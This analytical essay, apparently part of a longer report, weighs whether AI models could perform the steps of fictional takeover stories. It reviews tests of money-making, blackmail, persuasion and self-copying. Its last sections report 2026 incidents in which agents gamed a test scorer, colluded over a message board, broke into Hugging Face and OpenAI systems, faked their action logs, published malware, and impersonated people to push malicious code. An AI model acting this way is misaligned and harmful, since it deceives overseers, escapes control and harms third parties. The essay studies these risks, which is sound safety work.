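An AI's hardware and software make it think fast, but it has to learn to use the time well. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scores higher. The model can also ask its user a question and carry on with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. An AI conspiring to seize power would need the same ability to work around slow humans, which here is an ordinary convenience for office work.

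Training a model to lead a team of agents helps it less with self-copying. Starting another agent can mean starting another copy of the same model, so the model may have done this thousands of times in training. But it did so with a tool made for the purpose, on computers its developer provided, and an escaping AI would have neither.

Models also practice parts of building a successor. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports from early tests that Astra can help choose and train models, label their data and direct other agents. None of these tasks involves Astra secretly passing on its own aims to a successor, which is the hard part of what Agent-4 does.

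Developers can try to remove an inclination while leaving the skill in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company improved the model's behaviour through changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning. On hard hacking problems similar to those in the July incident, speculation about other agents and how to contact them appeared in 43% of a sample of Sol's attempts, compared with under 4% for Astra.

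These figures come from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, so some of the fall may only mean that Astra writes less of it down. But at least some of the improvement is in Astra's behaviour. In a separate test with a message board full of improper instructions, Astra followed none of them, whereas Sol followed them 52% of the time.

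### What can't be practised

Reinforcement learning works best when a model can try something many times and get a reliable score. For example, a program can be scored on whether it runs, and a team of agents on whether it finishes its job. But nobody can repeatedly test ways of running a country without workers, or send a thousand forged messages to a real defence ministry. To train a model on these steps, a developer would have to simulate them.

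The AI in the forum scenario learns business this way, in a simplified economy, and the story assumes that its skills transfer "pretty well" to the real one. A simulated ministry's reactions would depend on its designers' assumptions or on the output of the language models playing its officials. If those reactions were unrealistic, more practice would only make the AI better at dealing with the simulated officials.

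## Controlled tests of AI models on single and chained steps

Researchers have tested models on several steps from the takeover stories, including making money, blackmail, persuasion and self-copying. Most tests cover a single step and can measure how often or how well a model performs it. A takeover would also require the model to combine many steps, which only a few tests measure.

### Making money

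In Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine. Petersson (2025) notes that it also tests the ability to acquire capital, which many dangerous scenarios require. Ordering stock or setting a price is easy, but the models had to keep doing such tasks for more than 20 million tokens. Every model failed in some runs, for instance after forgetting an order or misreading a delivery schedule.

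Newer models do much better, even though Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* added suppliers who may try to cheat them. Each model starts with $500 and is scored only on its bank balance after a simulated year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best models work at a steady rate all year and find good prices.

Some models lied to get those prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper competing offer. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints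 that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 coordinated their prices, though Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed.

Human traders have done all of this, so the models had plenty of precedents. The models' cheating is weaker evidence about what they want, because their instructions made profit the only measure of success. In one competitive version, the prompt also threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown, as quoted in *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the testing of Claude Mythos Preview.

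Models don't always cheat under this pressure. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and used none of their deceptive tactics, but also earned less. Honesty may not fully explain the lower earnings, since Opus 4.8 also did worse on a test of drawing floor plans from photographs.

Models have struggled more with real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Anthropic wrote in a second report in December 2025 that employees had goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Better models and tools later made the store profitable, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, people could still manipulate it and it ran into legal trouble.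 Wall Street Journal reporters talked another AI-run vending machine into giving away everything it had, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In the newest test with real money, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest models thought up and ran fifteen businesses, all of which lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) says that each business had $1,000, a bank account and 77 hours. It could not contact strangers uninvited, and it had to deliver within 24 hours.

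| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra lost the least because it was the least active, spending little on advertising and reading the delivery rule so literally that it turned paying customers away. Neon twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

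If an advanced processor costs $2 an hour to rent, the fifteen businesses' combined revenue of $826 would pay for Sable's 2,000 processors for about 12 minutes. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the businesses had only three days and had to follow rules that Sable ignores. The test measures honest trade, so it is little evidence of how much a model could steal. A similar trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), brought in no revenue, although one model billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done.

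AI agents have done better at hiring. Fortune (2026) reports that when Andon Labs' AI-run café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. An agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. But Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, and an escaped AI would have to find people willing to work without that guarantee.

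### Blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models working in simulated companies. In its best-known scenario, a model handles a company's email, which reveals that an executive is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in at least 79%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong, then attempted it anyway.

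Critics objected that the setting was contrived. Anthropic partly agreed, stressing that the tests pushed models towards certain acts by limiting their choices (Fortune, 2025). In thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, one of the researchers says that they had optimised the prompts for an earlier Claude model. The 96% therefore comes from a search for situations that produce blackmail and doesn't estimate how often an ordinary office agent would try it. The test also measured willingness to blackmail much more than skill at it, because the models found their compromising material in the inbox, whereas Montesinos spent years collecting his on Peruvian officials.

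But the researcher was surprised that the same prompts worked on other companies' models. This suggests a common source, such as the pretraining text that Anthropic later blamed. The contrived setting may also have lowered the blackmail rate in some runs. When Claude had to state whether it thought the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged a test.

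Later models have mostly stopped behaving harmfully in these scenarios. A retest of 22 models, posted on an online forum, found harmful behaviour in no more than 1% of runs with recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, even when the instructions promised that no human would review their actions. However, DeepSeek V3.2 chose to let a person die in every run of another of the scenarios. The low rates are good evidence about these scenarios, but the scenarios are now famous, and newer models may recognise them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used new scenarios and still found leading models sabotaging code and helping with fraud in simulations.

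### Persuasion

The radio studies of Nazi Germany and Rwanda left open whether private conversation persuades people better than broadcasting. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 76,977 British adults. Each rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat with one of 19 models. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

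Tailoring the argument to the individual, however, added less than one point. This is some evidence that tailoring would give Agent-5 little advantage over a radio station, but the chats averaged nine minutes, and Agent-5 gets to know officials over months. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence helped more than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

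Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then set newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people with a talent for persuasion and up to £1,000 to win. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the conversations moved people's views towards the persuader's side by these amounts:

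| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their performance by a statistically significant amount. The AI tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, so it seems to win by making more factual claims in the same time. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were poor at telling them apart.

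For a takeover, changing what people do matters more than changing the opinions they report. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. In the contest with experts, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Fundraisers who had worked for a firm that once collected for the charity raised the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21p.

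Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's 12.9-point effect on opinions had shrunk to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' effect had become undetectable. People who were asked for a new donation about four and a half months after their conversation gave no more than anyone else. An adviser who talks to a minister every day could renew the effect, but a stranger whom an AI persuades to do something risky next month might lose interest before then.

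The participants had also agreed to take part and had little to lose. Giving a pound to charity is a much smaller step than ordering troops to act, and no experiment has tested whether a model can persuade an official to commit a crime.

### Self-copying

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench in April 2025. It divides self-copying into 86 tasks in 20 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the groups, or on 9 if only the hardest versions counted. But the score measures how often a model succeeds at least once in ten tries, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of tries would score about 50%. For an AI that had to avoid detection, the failed tries might matter more than the success.

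The Institute later reported that success rates on its self-copying tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The adaptive worm of 2026 also spread through most of its test network. Since self-copying has no human precedent, these results are evidence that a model can do things people have never done. But the component tasks resemble ordinary computer administration, so a model may still be limited to what it has practised.

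### Joining known steps together

The Institute, known as AISI, has also tested whether models can carry out a long sequence of steps. Its simulated attack on a company's network has 32 steps, each dependent on earlier ones. AISI gave seven models 10 million tokens each. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. Raising the allowance to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

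Within months, models were completing all 32 steps. AISI reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second exercise, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Small differences in success rate at each step become large differences over a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% success rate at each step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. These rates include retries, which the exercises allowed freely. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

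This is the best evidence so far that a model could combine familiar steps into a takeover, because the model tested joined dozens of known steps without anyone telling it what to do next. But every step took place on a computer that responded at once, and a failed command usually returned an error message.

Models have done less well at chains of steps that involve people and institutions. The agent Luna could buy stock, set prices and hire staff, but Axel Backlund of Andon Labs said that although it could do each task individually, it might lack something more strategic. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the real work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. In both cases the models had most of the separate skills, and it was harder to identify what they lacked.

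Strategy games test longer plans against opponents. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, then move their armies at the same time, and they can break their promises. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

However, Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program that predicted the other players' moves and calculated a good response. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), by Wongkamjan and colleagues, studied two dozen further games and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and was still weak at deception and persuasion. One would expect almost the opposite from a system that had only learned to talk like a schemer.

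Ordinary language models have since played Diplomacy without such a planner. In 2025, the media company Every ran a contest between AI models, and OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by deceiving its allies. All the players were models, though, and deception that works on them may not work on a human general. The same caveat applies to the vending machine cartels.

### Why the results don't reveal how models plan

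A model that invents a cheaper offer may have predicted that the supplier would lower its price, or it may be copying what hagglers do in thousands of stories and business books. Either way, it writes the same email. For any fixed list of situations, a set of ready-made responses could produce exactly the same choices as any given agent that plans by simulation.

A model's explanation of its move is weak evidence that it worked out the consequences itself. Fable 5 predicted a consequence when it wrote that it saw an opportunity to profit while locking its rival "into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." But the strategy is common, and descriptions of it usually include what it achieves, so a model could learn the move and the prediction together.

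The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that a world model can be recovered from an agent's choices alone, but only if those choices cover many different goals. Vending-Bench and the network exercises don't meet this condition, because Vending-Bench sets only one goal, a larger bank balance, and a network exercise always has the same final step.

A better test would add a rule that no existing text describes. Suppose a prompt mentioned once that simulated customers buy twice as much the day after the machine sells out of crisps. Running out of crisps is normally a failure. A model that worked out the consequences would let the crisps run out on purpose and order extra stock for the next day, while a model relying on habit would probably keep the crisps topped up until it learned otherwise from its results.

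Even a good result wouldn't end the argument, because a sceptic could say the model had learned a very general habit of exploiting odd rules. But at some point habits become so general that whether we call them simulation no longer matters for safety.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues came close to comparing the two approaches directly. They trained open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this made no significant difference. They also trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points and made a small model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points.

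The system chose between untried replies by predicting their effects, which is counterfactual simulation, although it looked only one message ahead. As with Cicero, the researchers had added the predictor from outside the language model. Even if Sutton and LeCun are right that language models lack foresight, people could still build a system with foresight around one. For a takeover, it would make little difference which part of the system did the predicting.

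### New mathematics

In mathematics, AI has clearly gone beyond what people had done. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer has checked the proof.

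Nobody had published such a proof, so the agents could not have copied it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the central idea came from people, but the agents still had to turn it into a complete proof.

The result refutes the simplest version of the sceptics' view, that a language model can only repeat what its training text contains. It doesn't refute Sutton, who had already made an exception for mathematics. In a computer-checked proof, a program can determine within seconds whether each step follows from the previous ones, so the agents can try a step instead of having to predict whether it will work.

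The number of agents also mattered. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about as much work as one agent working continuously for 100 years. Most of their attempts presumably failed, but a wrong proof uses only computing time and doesn't make the next attempt harder.

### Why politics may be different

In politics the agents would have no proof checker. A minister who agrees to a secret proposal may be sincere or stalling, or may have already called the police, and it can take months to find out which. An agent that checks one idea a minute gets 1,440 results a day, but one that has to wait a week to see how an official reacts gets only 52 a year, and the official will have changed in the meantime.

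Failures can also expose the plot. Ten thousand agents can work on the same equation without making it harder to solve, but ten thousand approaches to army officers would alert the whole army. The ability to make many attempts at once, which produced the Navier–Stokes proof, would then work against the AI.

Some parts of politics give quick feedback. The persuasion experiments measured changes of opinion within minutes, and an AI with millions of users could run similar experiments on them continuously. The results of drafting speeches, raising money and testing advertisements are also easy to measure. An AI could become far better than any human campaigner at these tasks without learning how a cabinet behaves in a crisis, because crises are rare and each is different.

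An AI could also practice on small targets, as the Spanish and Portuguese did for decades before their largest conquests. But if the targets were real, the attempts would leave witnesses. The Portuguese could sail on to a port that hadn't heard of them, while an AI would have more trouble finding targets that hadn't heard about its earlier attempts.

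## Incidents in which AI systems took such steps

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into computers at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, during a test. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company or work together. This is the closest real case of AI agents coordinating without physical bodies, although they were trying to pass the test and showed no sign of seeking power over people.

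Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent gets a target program and one particular flaw, and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access.

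Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they all shared an internal service for installing software. Late on 8 July, one agent used the service to leave a message asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

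Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI did not have in place.

The agents thought Hugging Face might hold clues about the scorer. On 10 July one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in. They learned little about the scorer, though according to OpenAI they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

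Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Get shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| See what was there | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
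| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of them were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and were just looking for something interesting. But two thirds sought infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for almost any purpose. The AIs in the takeover stories collect computers for the same reason, so an agent that doesn't want power can take some of the same steps as one that does.

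### How the agents worked together

These agents had some reason to compete, since OpenAI scored each one separately, but they cooperated anyway. Wijk and colleagues saw no agents using the others' work without contributing, and some agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group.

The sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Agents that had already seen their flag believed that the scorer would disqualify them. Recruiters looked for agents in that position or with little time left. One such agent still had a large budget when others pressed it to end its run early. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A human conspirator who expects the government to shoot him whether or not he acts also has little reason to hold back.

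One agent became the main organiser of the cheating projects, though others led the attack itself. It sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Agents claimed ownership of shared equipment and could call a hold or a veto, but these rules worked unevenly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. After another agent accidentally impersonated a colleague, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

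People run projects in much the same way, so the agents could have learned all of this from text or from being trained in teams. But nobody had told them to apply it here, and they rebuilt it among strangers in less than a week. Nepal's protesters also organised online, but they needed crowds in the street to put their choice into effect, whereas everything the agents wanted was on a computer.

There is also some evidence of foresight. One agent had proposed an experiment that put its own task at risk, and was about to try an ambitious version. It then estimated the chance of ruining its result at above 10%, perhaps above 20%, and the chance of any benefit at below 5%, so it gave up the attempt. Whether or not these estimates were accurate, the agent was comparing actions it had not yet taken. The group's predictions were often bad. Agents repeatedly mispredicted when their computers would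 restart, and they misunderstood the scorer from the start. They could plan at length from a false belief but had no easy way to find out that it was false.

### Hiding, refusing and informing

The agents expected the scorer to read their records, so they looked for ways to falsify them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contain faked entries, all of them small tests as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell. The faking resembles the deletion of logs in AI Futures Project's story, except that Agent-4 was deceiving people. The real agents wrote constantly about fooling automated checks and hardly ever about fooling humans. This difference may not help much in practice, because human investigators rely on the same records.

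Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. A third asked the board for permission to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. An agent that had found some of the stolen credentials vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the third agent obeyed.

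None of the agents alerted a human, and a search of the records found only three to six that considered it. A human plot of this size would almost certainly have had an informer. The agents had no obvious way to report anything, which may partly explain why none did, but they didn't look for one either.

### Who found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model. Its staff had used AI to spot the attack and then to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run themselves. This is an early case of using AI to defend against fast AI agents, and it worked, though only after the attackers had been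 inside the company's systems for a weekend.

OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model set off an alarm when they took administrator control of parts of OpenAI's research systems, using material that earlier agents had left behind. The following day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

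There had been earlier warnings. In May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using a message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the shared service offline on 5 July, after the agents overloaded it, and started again with an empty one. Agents had a new message board running within two days of the tests resuming.

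OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while an earlier board was in use. If the training rewarded agents that used the board, deleting the messages would not have removed that habit from the model's weights. Sable deliberately plants thoughts in its own training. There is no sign that these agents meant to do this, but the effect on a later version could be much the same.

The victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. That makes it hard to see this summer's incidents as a publicity stunt, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

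The investigators' limited independence is a better reason for caution. OpenAI restricted them to events up to 13 July, which excluded the takeover of its own systems, and could remove confidential material from their report. They couldn't run the main model. They also had far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that its description of one agent's deception was too charitable, and they admit that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

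### Break-ins at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 6 of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were looking for a flag and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the internet connected by mistake.

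The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and kept attacking. An internal research model stopped. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published the software, which ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it.

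Mythos 5 also tried to raise money. It needed a phone number to open an email account, and it tried several ways to get the money to buy one. All of them failed, and it found an email service that didn't require a number. The sum it sought was tiny compared with Sable's thefts. But the model decided on its own to seek money because it needed it for something else, while in Vending-Bench and the other business tests, making money was the assigned goal.

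Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic suspected that training tasks that reward cheating had contributed, so it trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. This supports Anthropic's suspicion but doesn't prove that such tasks contributed to the original incidents.

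Meta had a similar case, also involving Irregular. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had used a security flaw to break into another company's systems during a test. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter to Meta's chief executive. WUWM (2026) reported that Meta wouldn't give further details of what the model had done, so the case can only be matched to the general step of breaking into a server.

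### An agent that deceived real people

The case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is closer to the parts of the takeover scenarios that involve people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

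In the most serious run, an agent trying to complete the exercise attempted to slip malicious code into free software used by the public. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. It also sent real people files and messages, some of which contained harmful code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look innocent. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour.

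People had done something very similar. In 2024 an engineer discovered that someone calling himself Jia Tan had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, after working on the project for more than two years. Several other accounts, probably fake, had pressed its tired maintainer to share control. The story was widely covered online, so Mythos 5 may well have read it. The agent either copied the pressure tactic or reinvented it, but was far less patient. Jia Tan had first spent years earning trust through useful work, which made the pressure effective.

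In another part of the case, which had no such model, one agent left public messages inviting other agents on the same exercise to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

LeCun blamed that summer's incidents on badly designed sandboxes. That fits OpenAI's case fairly well, but AISI's agents didn't break out of anything, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. A tighter sandbox would have kept the agent away from the maintainer, but bad sandbox design doesn't explain why the agent was willing to deceive a person when nobody had suggested it. AISI still can't tell how far the agent believed that the people involved were real. It also admits that the instructions didn't forbid such behaviour and, in some runs, wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution.

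### Agents with people behind them

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions. The operators had told Claude that it was doing security testing for a legitimate company.

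In the takeover stories, an AI usually uses people as its proxies. Here people used Claude as theirs and lied to it about the purpose of the work, much as Clymer's U3 lies to its biotech staff. The case is good evidence that a model can carry out most of an intrusion, but no evidence that a model would start one, because people chose the targets and kept what they stole. Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its own service, which it couldn't have done if the group had run a model on the group's own computers.

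The British mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry ran a less harmful experiment with an agent called Cass, which tried to earn money to keep running. Sable did freelance work for a similar purpose. But Fry set up the situation, so Cass's behavior is weaker evidence of what an agent would do unprompted than Mythos 5's search for the price of a phone number.

AI agents can also hire people openly for physical errands through RentAHuman, a website that opened for this purpose in early 2026. People who sign up already expect to work for a machine, whereas North Korea's recruits had to believe they were working for an ordinary company. An AI using the site would still need money, and would have to hide the purpose of any errand that people would refuse to do if they knew it.

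### Why the incidents don't give a rate

These cases show that agents sometimes coordinate in secret, break into companies and invent people without anyone telling them to, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often this happens. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs and broke into real systems in about 0.004% of Anthropic's, a difference of nearly 2,000 times. Much of the gap exists because AISI had given its agents internet access and counted anything they did outside the exercise, while Anthropic had meant to keep its agents offline and counted only break-ins.

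The runs weren't independent either. Most of AISI's 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents built on what it had left behind. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined within hours because others already had, so the 700 attackers don't represent 700 independent decisions.

The reported cases are also only the ones that somebody caught. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April, but the company didn't find it until July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Neither of the two victims the company had reached by then had noticed anything. The agents at Hugging Face were conspicuous and made little effort to hide from people, so agents that tried to hide may be missing from the record. On the other hand, most of these cases come from hacking tests with the usual safeguards switched off, which probably makes agents look worse than they are in ordinary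 use.

METR had already documented dozens more such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst. These logs would be most useful if they also recorded how many runs had no incident.

It is even harder to judge whether agents would combine such steps to gain control. One of METR's investigators thinks the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from the simple test-cheating of early 2026 to a full takeover. On this view, the next stage would be a group of agents that hides inside an AI company, recruits each new model and gradually takes over the company's work. The events of 19 July make the start of that path more plausible, because agents gained control of some of OpenAI's systems and used what their predecessors had left.

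But the agents were still pursuing a test score. For the later stages of a takeover, they would need a goal that outlasted the test and computers that nobody could take away. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. The investigators never learned why. The attack had mostly died down before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.
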